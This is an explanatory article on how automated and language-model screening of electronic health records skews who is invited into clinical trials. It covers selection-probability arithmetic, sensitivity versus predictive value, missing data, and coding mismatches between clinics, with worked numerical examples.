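# Selection effects when AI systems decide who is invited into studies and evaluations

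## From records to invitations, and how a sample becomes skewed

In medicine, choosing whom to invite into a study now often starts with automated screening, in which software sorts patients' records into people to invite and people to pass over. The software may be a simple database query or a language model. The people it passes over rarely learn that the study existed, so most never get the chance to accept or refuse. If they differ from those invited in ways that affect what the study measures, the result will contain an error that a larger sample does not shrink, which statisticians call selection bias.

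Researchers met this problem long before anyone automated selection. It also extends beyond medicine, since AI companies use software to help choose the people who rate and test their systems. But most of the evidence comes from clinical trials, where the mechanics are easiest to see.

### What the software does in trial recruitment today

Much recruitment still consists of people reading files. *Translating evidence into practice*, which covers adapting one language-model tool for routine use, describes study coordinators going through patient records and checking each case against detailed eligibility criteria. The work is slow, and some trials end early because of it. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* that 22.7% of interventional cancer trials end early, about a third of them because of trouble finding patients. Hospitals therefore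 have a strong reason to let software do the first pass through their electronic health records, the digital files of coded fields and free-text notes they keep on each patient.

Officially, the software only proposes candidates. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026) points out that under Good Clinical Practice, the international rules for running trials, the investigator must determine who is eligible and cannot delegate that to a system. At a trial site, this often means only that a coordinator compares each name on the software's list with the source record before entering it in the trial's log.

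That safeguard protects only against wrong names on the list, because no coordinator opens the files of people who are missing from it. So a tool that merely proposes names to staff still determines, in effect, who is left out.

How much this matters depends on where in the process the software is used. Fang and colleagues tested their system, TrialGPT 2.0, at a cancer center in Chicago from February to July 2026. For each of 27 patients, the software and the clinical reviewers drew up separate lists of suitable trials, and a board of specialists chose from both. If the software missed a trial that the reviewers had found, the omission did no harm, so the software could only add options. Trials that it found and the routine process had missed made up 69% of the board's final recommendations. If the same software screened first and staff saw only its output, its omissions would be final. TrialGPT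 2.0 looks for trials to suit a patient, but the same logic applies when recruiters look for patients to suit a trial, as most do.

Some designs fall in between. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* (Kern, 2026) addresses cases that matching systems cannot settle because eligibility data are missing or uncertain. Patients in such cases often have to wait for manual review. Kern built a semiautonomous system to resolve the ambiguity during prescreening, but has so far tried it only on synthetic cases.

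### One person's path to enrolment

Suppose researchers are testing a drug for heart failure. Their target population, the people they want to draw conclusions about, is everyone in the region with the condition. One of them is a 68-year-old woman. She has to get through six steps to end up in the sample.

To enrol in a trial, a patient must first have a record at a participating hospital. The automated screening then has to flag that record, and a coordinator has to agree that she looks suitable. Someone has to send an invitation that reaches her, and she has to accept it. She then attends an assessment where trial staff apply the formal criteria, and she enrols if she passes. Trialists also call this visit "screening", though it need not involve any software.

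Each step has a probability, counted among people who got through the step before. Her overall selection probability is the product:

P(in sample) = P(record) × P(flagged) × P(confirmed) × P(invited) × P(accepts) × P(enrols)

With invented but plausible values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.66, the product is about 0.19. If the way her clinic keeps notes makes the software half as likely to flag her, the product also halves, to just under 0.10. Small disadvantages compound too. Someone whose chances are a tenth lower than another person's at each of the six steps ends up with 53% of that person's overall chance. If the chance at any step is zero, the overall chance is zero. UIC's *Electronic health records can contain bias, potentially impacting clinical trials* notes that people without access to health care have no electronic record. A recruitment process that starts from records therefore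 cannot reach them, however good the software is.

The best available evidence on which step skews the sample most is indirect. Lees, Crowther and colleagues (2024), in *Participant characteristics and exclusion from phase 3/4 industry funded trials*, obtained individual data on 72,178 people who had entered the formal assessment for one of 52 trials in chronic conditions. Of these, 34% did not enrol. Older people and ethnic minorities were barely more likely to fail the assessment, which suggests that it is not the main place where trials lose them. The odds of failing rose by about 2% with each decade of age and were about 5% higher for black than for white patients, with an interval that included no difference. Sex mattered more in some conditions. In the hypertension trials, women made up 53% of the people who failed and 42% of those who enrolled.

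The same group had earlier found that participants in 116 such trials were younger and had fewer other illnesses than ordinary patients with the same condition. Since the formal assessment explains little of that gap, Lees and colleagues suspect that it arises earlier, when people are invited. They reach this conclusion by elimination, however, and local staff may have informally excluded people without recording it. Nobody can check directly, because neither the ClinicalTrials.gov registry nor the CONSORT checklist, which many journals use for trial reports, required researchers to report how many people they had invited.

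### Queries, ranking models and language models

The flagging step can work in quite different ways.

A **database query** checks coded fields, such as diagnoses, ages, prescriptions and laboratory values, against the trial's criteria rewritten as logical conditions, and lists everyone who meets all of them. The method is cheap and easy to inspect, but Aggarwal and Bhatt (2026), in *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials*, observe that a large fraction of the information about eligibility is in free-text notes, which a query on coded fields cannot search. The conditions can also be wrong before the query runs. Wójcik and colleagues report that when software translates written criteria into database conditions, it sometimes invents content or maps a criterion to the wrong code.

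To build a **trained ranking model**, developers take past records, each with a label such as whether staff judged the patient eligible, and fit a statistical model that predicts the label from the record. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention*, reviewed 121 studies published up to June 2024 and found methods ranging from logistic regression to random forests and gradient-boosted trees (which combine many small decision rules). The model gives each patient a score, or a yes or no once someone has set a cut-off. The cut-off often depends more on staff time than on medical criteria. If a clinic can telephone 50 people and the model ranks 400, the patient in 51st place gets no call, whatever their score.

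A **language model reading notes** takes the free text and criteria written in ordinary sentences, and returns a judgement with reasons. RECTIFIER, a prominent example, was developed for a heart-failure trial and later compared with manual screening in a randomised trial. It retrieves relevant passages from a patient's notes and answers questions about criteria that the coded fields cannot settle. In the earlier evaluation that Aggarwal and Bhatt describe, its accuracy on 13 criteria ranged from 97.9% to 100%, compared with 91.7% to 100% for trained study staff, and it cost about 11 cents a patient. The method has begun to move beyond the research hospital. KFF's podcast episode *Bench to Bedside at AI Speed* (2026) features RECTIFIER in a conversation with a cardiologist who runs a startup selling AI tools for research and patient care.

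Newer systems of this type return more than a yes-or-no answer. TrialGPT 2.0 sorts trials into "Highly Recommended", "Possible Match" and "Low Fit", and lists separately the evidence for eligibility, the evidence against it, and the information it could not find. Leach, Klusty and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an AI Reasoning-Enabled System for Patient-Clinical Trial Matching*, treat eligibility as something that changes over time, so their prototype can also suggest what would make an ineligible patient eligible later, whereas a yes-or-no list would drop that patient.

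TrialGPT 2.0 follows a local "matching policy" that sets which eligible trials to favor, for example treatments over registries. Fang and colleagues reasonably defend this on clinical grounds, since a patient may qualify for many trials that no sensible doctor would recommend. But each preference built into the ranking can also raise or lower a person's chance of hearing about a study. Hospitals can also run a query first and then use a language model on the remaining patients, but the language model can't recover anyone the query has already dropped.

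### How large is the error?

Write p for a person's selection probability and Y for whatever the study measures. Researchers want the average of Y over the whole target population, and they estimate it with the average in their sample. People with a high p turn up in the sample more often, so in a large sample the average settles near mean(pY) / mean(p). Subtracting the true average gives the error:

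error = mean(pY) / mean(p) − mean(Y) = Cov(p, Y) / mean(p)

Cov(p, Y), the covariance, is the average of the product pY minus the product of the two averages. It is positive when people who are likely to be included also tend to have high values of Y, negative when they tend to have low values, and zero when p and Y have no linear relation. *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (2018) gives an exact version for a sample that has already been drawn, in which p is 1 for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else, so mean(p) is the fraction of the population sampled.

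Take a target population of 1,000 in two groups.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in target population | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Selection probability p | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.68 (mean) |
| Mean of Y | 10 | 4 | 8.2 |
| Expected number in sample | 560 | 120 | 680 |
| Share of sample | 82.4% | 17.6% | 100% |

Group B makes up 30% of the population but 17.6% of the sample. The sample mean is (560 × 10 + 120 × 4) / 680 = 8.94, which is 0.74 above the population mean of 8.2. The formula gives the same difference. Mean(pY) is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1.6 = 6.08, so the covariance is 6.08 − 0.68 × 8.2 = 0.504, and 0.504 / 0.68 = 0.74.

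Multiplying the population by a thousand leaves the error at 0.74, with a very narrow margin of uncertainty around the wrong number. Halving both probabilities, to 0.4 and 0.2, also leaves it at 0.74, because the covariance and the mean of p also halve. The probabilities affect the error only through their sizes relative to each other.

Comparing each group's share of the sample does not always expose the problem. Suppose group B contains 150 people with Y = 2 and 150 with Y = 6, and the software finds the first set with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. Group B still supplies 120 people, the same 17.6% as before, but their average Y in the sample is now 5 instead of 4, and the overall estimate rises to 9.12.

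*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply in a dispute over large COVID-19 surveys, stresses that the formula does not directly apply when the recorded values of Y contain errors. Selection error and measurement error can then partly cancel, so a small total error can hide serious problems with both. The formula is also about averages, and selection sometimes distorts relationships between variables less. *To weight or not to weight?*, a comparison of three large biobanks linked to health records, concluded that correcting for selection was not crucial for exploring how diagnoses cluster.

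### Skewed samples, biased estimates and unfair access

People use "selection bias" loosely, and even specialists disagree about what it means. *A novel framework for classification of selection processes in epidemiological research* cites one textbook tradition that uses the term for a distorted estimate of an effect, and another that uses it for the error that arises when the people in a study don't represent the target population. It helps to consider the make-up of the sample, the accuracy of the estimate and the fairness of the process separately, since any one of them can go wrong without the others.

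A sample is unrepresentative when its composition differs from that of the target population, but this doesn't necessarily bias the estimate. If Y averaged 10 in both groups of the example, group B would still be underrepresented, but the covariance would be zero and the estimate would be exactly right. A sample can also match the population perfectly on age, sex and ethnicity and still give a biased estimate, because the software tends to find people with high values of Y within each category.

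Unfair access concerns who got the chance to take part. In the example, 60% of group B missed out, compared with 20% of group A. If the study offers a promising treatment, those people lose a possible benefit whether or not the estimate is accurate. Analysts may be able to correct the estimate afterwards by reweighting, which means counting under-selected people more heavily. This works only if everyone had some chance of selection, as *Gradient-Boosted Pseudo-Weighting* (2025) assumes, and it doesn't give the people who missed out a chance to take part.

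A change of software can affect access and accuracy independently. If a better tool doubles probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, everyone's access improves but the bias stays the same. A similar distinction applies to the Chicago results, where TrialGPT 2.0 raised the number of patients with at least one recommended trial by 90.9%. That is good evidence of wider access for the patients whom doctors had referred to the board, but the figure does not show whether different kinds of patient gained equally.

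### Why a randomised trial can survive a skewed sample

Randomised trials have a protection against skewed samples that surveys lack. Participants are assigned to the treatment or the comparison at random after they enrol, so any skew in who enrols is the same in both arms, apart from chance differences. The difference in outcomes between the arms therefore correctly estimates the average effect of the treatment among the people who enrolled, a property researchers call internal validity.

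Studies without randomisation cannot assume that their groups are alike at the start. *Quantifying selection bias due to unobserved patients in pharmacoepidemiologic studies* examines comparisons between users of two kinds of inhaler who were in hospital with COVID-19. If frail patients on one inhaler were less likely to reach hospital than frail patients on the other, the two hospital groups would differ from the start and the comparison would be wrong.

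Whether a trial's result carries over to people outside it is a separate question, called external validity or generalisation. The same formula applies, with Y replaced by the benefit each person would get from the treatment. If the benefit is the same for everyone, or varies in ways unrelated to selection, the covariance is zero and the result carries over, but it does not if the people whom the process tends to miss would have responded differently.

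Using the numbers from the table again, suppose a drug halves the risk of a heart attack. Without it, 20% of group A and 8% of group B would have one, so the drug prevents 10 heart attacks per hundred people in A and 4 per hundred in B. A trial with the skewed sample will find that it prevents about 8.9 per hundred, which is right for the participants. The figure is 8.2 for the target population and only 4 for group B, less than half the trial's result. The drug still halves the risk in both groups, so the same trial can generalise well for the relative reduction in risk but badly for the absolute reduction, which doctors usually need when weighing side effects.

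A representative trial would not have helped a patient in group B much either if it reported only the overall figure of 8.2. That patient needs a separate estimate for group B, and the skew makes that estimate less precise. With 120 members of group B in the trial, each arm has about 60. Equal selection probabilities of 0.68 would have given 102 per arm, and a much better chance of detecting that the benefit is smaller in group B.

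### What recruiters see and what they miss

Two measures describe how well a screening tool works. Sensitivity is the share of eligible people it finds. Positive predictive value is the share of the people it flags who are eligible.

Recruiters learn the positive predictive value as they check each name on the list and see how often the software was right. To learn its sensitivity, they would need to know how many eligible people are missing from the list, but they don't open the files of people who aren't on it. Wójcik and colleagues call such a miss "largely invisible". They also note that enrolling an ineligible patient is a major protocol breach that an inspector can find, while overlooking an eligible one is just a recruitment loss. A site under that pressure will naturally tune its software to produce lists with few ineligible patients.

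A list with few ineligible names can still be badly skewed. Suppose the 1,000 people in the example are all eligible, the software's sensitivity is 0.8 in group A and 0.4 in group B, and the groups don't differ at any later step. Suppose the software also flags 62 ineligible people from group A and 13 from group B. The recruiter receives 755 names, of which 680 are eligible. The positive predictive value is 90% in both groups, so neither the list nor the eligibility checks would show the recruiter that the software found eligible people in group B at half the rate it did in group A.

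Positive predictive value also depends on the proportion of patients who are eligible. In the evaluation that Aggarwal and Bhatt describe, RECTIFIER had a sensitivity of 92.3% and a specificity (the share of ineligible people it correctly passed over) of 93.9%. At those rates, about 94% of the patients it flags will be eligible in a clinic where half of all patients are, but only about 63% will be in a clinic where one in ten is. Manual review in the same evaluation had a sensitivity of 90.1%, so human readers also missed eligible patients, about one in ten.

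To measure sensitivity, somebody has to read files that the software rejected. Fang and colleagues could do this at the National Cancer Institute, where the list had only nine trials and clinicians judged all of them for each patient. At the patient recruitment office of the National Institutes of Health, the list had 1,373 trials, and clinicians judged at most the ten that the system ranked highest. This showed how good the suggestions were, but the clinicians would not have noticed a suitable trial ranked 200th.

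In the studies Yin and colleagues pooled, tools for screening patients had an average sensitivity of 0.91, and tools for identifying groups of potential participants averaged 0.70, with an interval from 0.52 to 0.84. Most of the evidence in their review was retrospective, and fewer than half of the studies applied their tools to actual trials. Even a reliable average of 0.91 would not show whether selection is biased, because that depends on whether the 9% of eligible patients the tools miss resemble the rest. Only 14% of the studies addressed bias.

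## Missing data and people whose records are too thin to judge

Screening software often passes over eligible patients because their records lack information that the trial requires. These gaps are more common among healthier patients, and among those who have trouble getting care or have changed doctors, so they skew the sample as well as shrinking it.

### Why a field is empty

Suppose the heart-failure trial requires a recent kidney test, and the 68-year-old woman's record has an empty field for it. The simplest explanation is that nobody did the test, perhaps because her doctor saw no need for it.

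Care missing from one hospital's records may have been given at another. Williams (2021), in *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data*, points out that American patients often get care from several organisations whose records researchers cannot link. Similarly, when a patient changes doctors, the new clinic's file may start almost empty even if the patient has been ill for decades. Callies, Bodinier and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world validation of a multimodal LLM-powered pipeline*, cite a study of Medicare, the US insurance scheme for older people, in which only 4.5% of patients had their electronic records with a single software vendor and about a fifth had them spread over eight or more.

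Sometimes a patient's own clinic did the test, but the result was never entered in the right field of her record. Gurupur, Hooshmand and colleagues (2025), in *Incompleteness of Electronic Health Records*, trace such gaps to tired staff, confusing screens and systems that don't require an entry. They cite a Belgian study in which hospitals recorded even height and weight inconsistently. In other cases, the result is in a scanned letter or a handwritten note that the software cannot read.

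The remedy for a missing test result depends on why it is missing. Software can extract a result from a scanned letter, and linked records can supply one from another hospital, but if nobody did the test, someone has to do it now.

Statisticians classify missing data by what the probability of a value being missing depends on. Let M be 1 if a value is missing and 0 if it is present, let X be the data the record contains, and let Y be the value that may be missing.

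- Missing completely at random: P(M | X, Y) = P(M). A server fault that wipes one day's results would produce gaps like this.
- Missing at random: P(M | X, Y) = P(M | X). Doctors might test older patients more often, for example, but pay no attention to anything else that is related to the result.
- Missing not at random: P(M | X, Y) ≠ P(M | X). If doctors order a kidney test when they suspect, for reasons they don't write down, that the kidneys are failing, most of the missing results would have been normal.

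Williams warns that data in health records are seldom missing at random, and that a gap often means better health. Gaps can also result from poor access to care. Gurupur and colleagues cite work in which the records of patients who delayed care or struggled to pay for it often left out conditions that the patients themselves reported. Screening software usually can't tell whether a record is thin because the person didn't need a doctor or because they couldn't get to one.

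### Sicker patients have fuller records

It is hard to measure how closely records follow illness, because most measures of a patient's health come from the record itself. A patient with little data looks healthy for that reason alone. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) avoided much of this problem by studying people who had received an anaesthetic. Before a procedure, an anaesthetist examines the patient and rates their physical health on a standard scale. The anaesthetist can also ask the family, consult other doctors or order tests, so the rating depends much less on the hospital's existing records.

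The researchers drew 10,000 patients at random from 24,073 suitable cases at three New York hospitals. For each patient, they counted the days in the previous year with a recorded laboratory result and the days with a recorded medication order. The table gives these counts relative to the healthiest class, adjusted for age, sex, diagnosis, procedure, admission type and emergency status.

| Anaesthetist's rating | Share of patients | Days with laboratory results | Days with medication orders |
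|---|---|---|---|
| 1: healthy | 22.6% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2: mild disease | 47.8% | 1.47 | 1.74 |
| 3: severe disease | 25.0% | 3.38 | 4.78 |
| 4: constant threat to life | 4.6% | 5.05 | 6.85 |

The analysis adjusted for diagnosis, so restricting a trial to one disease probably won't avoid the problem. Among people with heart failure, for example, those with severe disease will tend to have fuller records. If the drug helps severe cases most, a trial that recruits people with fuller records will overstate the drug's average benefit.

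A quarter of the patients had no laboratory results for the year, and 54% had no medication orders. Requiring even one medication order would therefore have excluded more than half of them.

Healthy people can also have full records. The sample included 1,802 pregnant women and living organ donors, nearly all in the two healthiest classes. They averaged 6.5 days with laboratory results, compared with 3.4 for everyone else, because prenatal care and donor assessment involve routine testing. Even with them included, sicker patients had fuller records overall.

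Rusanov and colleagues caution that their patients had all needed an anaesthetic, mostly at a large referral centre, so the ratios may differ in ordinary clinics. They also counted the data in patients' records but did not screen anyone. How much a real list over-represents sick patients depends on how much data the screening requires.

### When one requirement pulls in two directions

Researchers using health records often keep only patients with reasonably complete files, such as those with at least one recorded diagnosis or a year of observation. Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues (2025), in *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records*, tested 19 such filters, one at a time, on four datasets covering about 12 million patients. Two came from medical centres, Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles and Columbia University in New York. The other two were UK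 Biobank and All of Us, a US research programme that set out to recruit a diverse group of volunteers.

Some filters removed most patients. At Cedars-Sinai, only 33% of patients had a recorded medication and only 18% had six years of observation. Sixteen of the 19 filters there removed a significantly larger share of Black patients than of white patients. At Columbia, 18 of the 19 removed a larger share of American Indian and Alaska Native patients than of any other group with a recorded race.

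These counts show how consistent the pattern is, but they are a poor guide to its size. Cedars-Sinai had about 373,000 Black patients and almost two million white patients, enough for even a tiny difference to be statistically significant.

In All of Us, the same filters removed much more similar shares of each group, although most groups still lost significantly more than white participants. Acitores Cortina and colleagues take this as evidence that a dataset can be both diverse and complete. That may be right, but everyone in All of Us had volunteered for research, and the analysis began by dropping the 30% who had no health record. Many people with the thinnest records may therefore already have been missing when the filters were applied.

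So a completeness requirement can favour sick patients and disfavour minority patients at the same time. Minority patients may also be sicker on average, so their share of the list could rise or fall. The example below uses an invented population of 1,000 and a rule that patients must have a laboratory result on file.

| | People | Chance of a result on file | Number on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
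| Majority, sicker | 200 | 0.9 | 180 |
| Majority, healthier | 600 | 0.5 | 300 |
| Minority, sicker | 100 | 0.7 | 70 |
| Minority, healthier | 100 | 0.3 | 30 |

Sicker people make up 43% of the 580 names on the list, compared with 30% of the population, while the minority makes up 17% of the list, compared with 20% of the population.

The same rule can make one estimate too high and another too low, depending on what the study measures. If 40% of the sicker people and 10% of the healthier ones go into hospital within a year, the true rate is 19%, but the rate among people on the list is 22.9%. If the study instead measures how many people have gone without a prescribed medicine because of its price, and the figure is 40% for the minority and 10% for the majority, the true rate is 16%, but the rate among people on the list is 15.2%.

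The minority's share can even rise. If 180 of its 200 members were sicker, 132 of them would reach a list of 612, making up 21.6% of it. An auditor who looked only at the overall share would see no problem, although each minority patient would still have a lower chance than an equally sick majority patient. To predict which way a particular sample will lean, someone therefore has to count who passes and who fails, by group and by severity of illness, even when the rule is known to favour the sick.

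### How much of what a trial asks for is on file

*Evaluation of data completeness in the electronic health record* (Köpcke, Trinczek and colleagues, 2013) tested whether records at five German university hospitals held the data needed to judge patients' eligibility for trials. Each hospital picked three trials. The researchers broke the trials' 351 eligibility criteria into 706 facts about a patient, such as having a certain disease or the date of a biopsy. For each fact, they checked whether the hospital's system had a structured field for it and what share of the department's recent patients had that field filled in. They multiplied the two to get the completeness.

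| Kind of fact | Field exists | Field filled in | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 95% | 94% | 89% |
| Sex | 100% | 89% | 89% |
| Disease, symptom or sign | 81% | 79% | 64% |
| Therapy or surgery | 74% | 46% | 34% |
| Diagnostic or laboratory result | 54% | 36% | 20% |
| Medication | 35% | 17% | 6% |
| All 706 facts | 55% | 64% | 35% |

The hospitals' records were most complete for information needed for billing and least complete for medication, which was rarely recorded in structured form. The figures are old, and they cover only structured fields because none of the hospitals could reliably extract facts from free text. Language models can now do that, but they cannot recover what staff never wrote down, and Köpcke and colleagues note that doctors seldom record that a patient does not have a condition. Kern cites studies of newer matching software in which 20% to 25% of patients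 still had records too incomplete or ambiguous to classify.

Small gaps also add up. If a trial needs ten facts and each is on file for 90% of patients, only 35% of patients will have all ten, assuming the gaps are independent. In reality, gaps cluster in the same people, so more than 35% of patients have a complete file, and the others are each missing several facts.

### Reject, accept, impute or ask

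When a patient's record is missing information about eligibility, a screener can treat the patient as ineligible or eligible, fill in a likely value, or pass the case to a person.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who are all in fact eligible for a trial, 600 visit the clinic often and 400 rarely. The trial requires a particular test result, which is on file for 90% of the frequent visitors and 50% of the infrequent ones.

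| Rule for unknowns | Frequent attenders on list | Infrequent attenders on list | Infrequent share | Chart reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 540 | 200 | 27% | 0 |
| Accept | 600 | 400 | 40% | 0 |
| Send to staff, who settle every case | 600 | 400 | 40% | 260 |
| Send to staff, who settle 80% of frequent and 40% of infrequent cases | 588 | 280 | 32% | 260 |

Rejecting people with missing data lowers the share of infrequent attenders from 40% of eligible people to 27% of the list. Often nobody chooses this rule. A database query for results below a threshold doesn't match an empty field, so the patient is excluded, and nobody notices unless someone checks the rejected files.

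The same query has the opposite effect when it checks exclusion criteria. If a trial bars people who have had a stroke, the software looks for a stroke code, finds none in a thin file and lets the patient through. Williams calls this "hidden missingness", meaning that a condition appears absent in the data when nobody looked for it. He distinguishes a "weak no", based on little information, from a "strong no", based on a lot.

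He illustrates the problem with 79,354 patients with type 2 diabetes. To establish each patient's medical history, he had between 2 and 1,437 past contacts with the health system. When he looked back only two years, the share with a recorded history of chest pain fell from 22% to 15%, and the share with depression from 25% to 21%. Thousands of the same patients would therefore have passed an exclusion criterion for one of these conditions that they failed when he used their full records. People with thin records thus tend to fail inclusion criteria and pass exclusion criteria, and the balance between the two depends on the trial.

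**Accepting** unknowns keeps all 1,000 eligible people, but it also lets in ineligible people who have no test result on file. If the clinic has another 600 infrequent attenders who would fail the test, and half of them have no result on file, the list gains 300 ineligible people and its positive predictive value falls to 77%.

**Imputing** means estimating a patient's missing value from similar patients who do have a result. It works well for many statistical analyses, where errors in individual values can average out. Screening is harder because it requires a yes or no for each person. Suppose the software fills in the most likely answer for patients who rarely attend. If 70% of the tested ones qualify, it will accept every untested one, including those who wouldn't qualify, whereas at 45% it will reject them all. Imputing also assumes that tested and untested patients with similar records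 would have similar results, which is doubtful when doctors order tests because they suspect something.

**Sending unknowns to staff** requires 260 chart reviews in the example, 60 for frequent attenders and 200 for infrequent ones. Callies and colleagues found that staff took about nine minutes on average to review a patient when software had prepared the case, and they cite an earlier figure of 50 minutes by hand. At those rates, the 260 reviews would take 39 hours with the software or 217 hours by hand, though checking one missing item should be quicker than a full review.

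Review helps only if the reviewer can find the answer, and the reviewer may have only the same thin record. The table's last row shows the result if staff settle 80% of the unknowns for frequent attenders but only 40% for infrequent ones. The infrequent attenders' share then reaches 32%, which recovers less than half of the loss. To recover the rest, someone would have to telephone the patients or offer them the test.

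When an item is missing, Kern's prescreening system automatically emails the investigator to ask about it. If there is no reply, it sends a second request after 24 hours and refers the case for manual review after 48. In a test with six ambiguous synthetic cases, the replies settled four. The other two replies contained nothing the system could use.

Some systems decide how to treat each missing fact separately. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SATIR*, assume that a doctor would have written down anything important about a patient. For each condition that the record doesn't mention, a language model rates its importance and uses that to decide whether the gap counts as a yes, a no or an open question. A patient whose record lists only appendicitis can match a trial for acute appendicitis, since doctors often leave out that detail, but not a trial for a ruptured appendix, which a doctor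 would surely have noted.

This is close to how an experienced coordinator reasons, and an expert can check each judgement because the system stores it. But it assumes that a doctor had the chance to notice the condition. That is reasonable for someone in hospital with a burst appendix, but much less so for depression or early kidney disease in someone who hasn't seen a doctor for three years. A rule that works well on average can still fail people who rarely see a doctor.

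### How language models handle a gap

Callies and colleagues show how much thin records matter outside a benchmark. Their pipeline, built at the company Inato, gives images of a patient's documents to OpenAI's o1 model, which judges whether the patient meets each trial criterion and can answer that there isn't enough information. It judged 93% of criteria correctly on a public benchmark of notes from 288 diabetic patients, but 87% on 485 real patients screened for 36 trials at 30 American sites.

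Experts had labelled every criterion in the benchmark as met or not met, but in the real records the correct answer was "unknown" for 28% of the 7,021 judgements. The pipeline recognised nearly all of these, yet over 80% of its errors came from cases where it had ruled a patient out. The site's staff agreed with it only 59% of the time when it decided that an exclusion criterion applied, but almost always when it decided in a patient's favour.

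The researchers suggest that coordinators were reluctant to exclude anyone because of an incomplete file without looking further. If so, part of the drop in accuracy reflects disagreement about how to handle thin records, not just mistakes in reading them. If the software had acted alone, nearly all its errors would have left people out. The evidence is limited because staff saw the software's answers before giving their own, the researchers inferred some labels from decisions about the whole patient, and five sites supplied 86% of the data. Newer models read better than o1, but better reading will not help when the file lacks the needed information.

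Other models do not always flag missing information. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen Flash, a low-cost language model, on hospital notes and screening questions. In one dataset, 142 of the 322 questions had no answer in the note. Qwen marked only 9.9% of those as lacking information, about three-quarters as "not met", and most of the rest as "met". For example, it answered "no" to a question about visual symptoms before admission, although the note described only a current neurological examination.

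A patient marked "not met" on an inclusion criterion is excluded. Even if a site has decided to send unknowns to staff, a model that usually answers "not met" when the record lacks the information will reject most of those patients before staff see them.

He and colleagues also tested JEV, a model that picks from fixed options and gives each a probability. It caught 56% of the unanswerable questions. On another dataset it caught 67%, compared with 40% to 49% for Qwen, but it also wrongly marked about 80 of 495 answerable questions as lacking information, compared with about 25 for Qwen. Each false alarm means another chart review. Letting Qwen reason before answering made no clear difference to overall quality, and on two of the three datasets Qwen caught slightly fewer unanswerable questions when it reasoned first. Of 30 unanswerable questions about heart function, Qwen caught 40% when it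 received each question separately and 83% when it received all the questions about a patient together. The researchers ran each version once, so some of that difference may be chance.

Larger models don't necessarily solve the problem. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (Murin, 2026) tested two sizes of GPT-5.4 on the same 1,500 hospital discharge summaries. Each model marked 17 items as "yes", "no" or "not documented", using three differently worded prompts that asked for the same thing. Agreement between the prompts was about 0.7 for both models, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Most of the disagreement disappeared when Murin merged "no" with "not documented". The answers mostly matched on whether a finding was present, but often differed on whether the doctor had ruled it out or never mentioned it. Murin had no correct answers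 to compare these with, so the study measures consistency, not accuracy. Still, a patient could be rejected under one wording of the prompt and sent for review under another.

Developers might use another language model to check how well a screening model handles gaps, since clinicians' time is expensive. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) found that such judges can be too generous. The study cut the second half of the user's last message from 50 medical conversations and had four models reply, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Two independent clinicians then rated a sample of 50 replies on whether they acknowledged the missing information or asked for it, as a good reply would. One clinician judged that 52% did and the other 70%, while four AI judges gave figures from 66% to 84% for the same sample.

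The cuts were crude, and some of the shortened messages could still be answered. Of the 28 replies where Afrasyab, a physician, judged that the cut had removed clinically relevant information, the AI judges approved 79% on average, while the two clinicians approved 46% and 68%. The data came from conversations, not trial records, so these percentages may not apply to screening. But a developer who wants to know whether a screening model detects when it lacks information it needs should have clinicians label at least a sample of the cases.

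## Coding differences between clinics, languages and patient groups

A patient's record can contain every fact a trial requires and still fail the screening because her clinic stored those facts in a form the query doesn't match. Clinics differ in their codes, units and phrasing. They also treat different groups of patients, so a query that fits one clinic's way of recording data can skew the sample even if it never refers to race, language or income.

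### How a sentence becomes a query

Doctors write eligibility criteria as sentences, but a database needs codes, numbers and dates. The hypothetical trial that Kern used to test the prescreening system required patients to have pancreatic adenocarcinoma, confirmed by a pathologist in the past six months. It also set upper limits for several blood tests, including 1.5 mg/dL for creatinine, a measure of kidney function. Whoever turns such criteria into a query has to decide details that the sentences leave open.

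| Part of the criterion | What someone must decide | How an eligible patient can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Which codes or phrases count | Her clinic uses a synonym or a neighbouring code |
| Unit | Whether to convert results | Her clinic reports a healthy creatinine as 80 µmol/L, and 80 is more than 1.5 |
| Time window | Whether the six months run from the biopsy, the report or its entry in the file | Her old hospital's report arrived without a date |
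| Threshold | Whether to use the latest result, the worst or an average | One bad result during an infection outweighs ten good ones |

Kern ran into the first of these problems because the software accepted only the term "pancreatic adenocarcinoma", while some of the synthetic cases used "pancreatic cancer". In one batch of 30, more than half of the verdicts did not match the answer key until Kern added the second term. The mistake showed up because the cases had an answer key, which is not available for a hospital's real patients.

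Matching patients to trials also requires a rule for combining the results on separate criteria. If a patient must match every criterion, a single coding mismatch is enough to exclude them. *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* (2025) warns that requiring a perfect match often drops patients who may still be eligible, and cites a study that got better results by giving important criteria more weight.

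### The same patient at two clinics

Suppose the 68-year-old woman with heart failure could attend either of two clinics. The International Classification of Diseases, the standard list of diagnosis codes, uses I50 for heart failure but I11.0 for heart failure due to high blood pressure. The first clinic records her illness as I50, and the second records the same illness as I11.0. Both codes are defensible, but a query for I50 finds her only if she attends the first clinic.

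If two clinics each have 500 eligible patients, and the first uses the code I50 for 90% of them and the second for 50%, a list based on that code will contain 450 people from the first clinic and 250 from the second. The second clinic has half of the eligible patients but makes up only 36% of the list. If it serves a poorer neighbourhood, poorer patients will be under-represented too.

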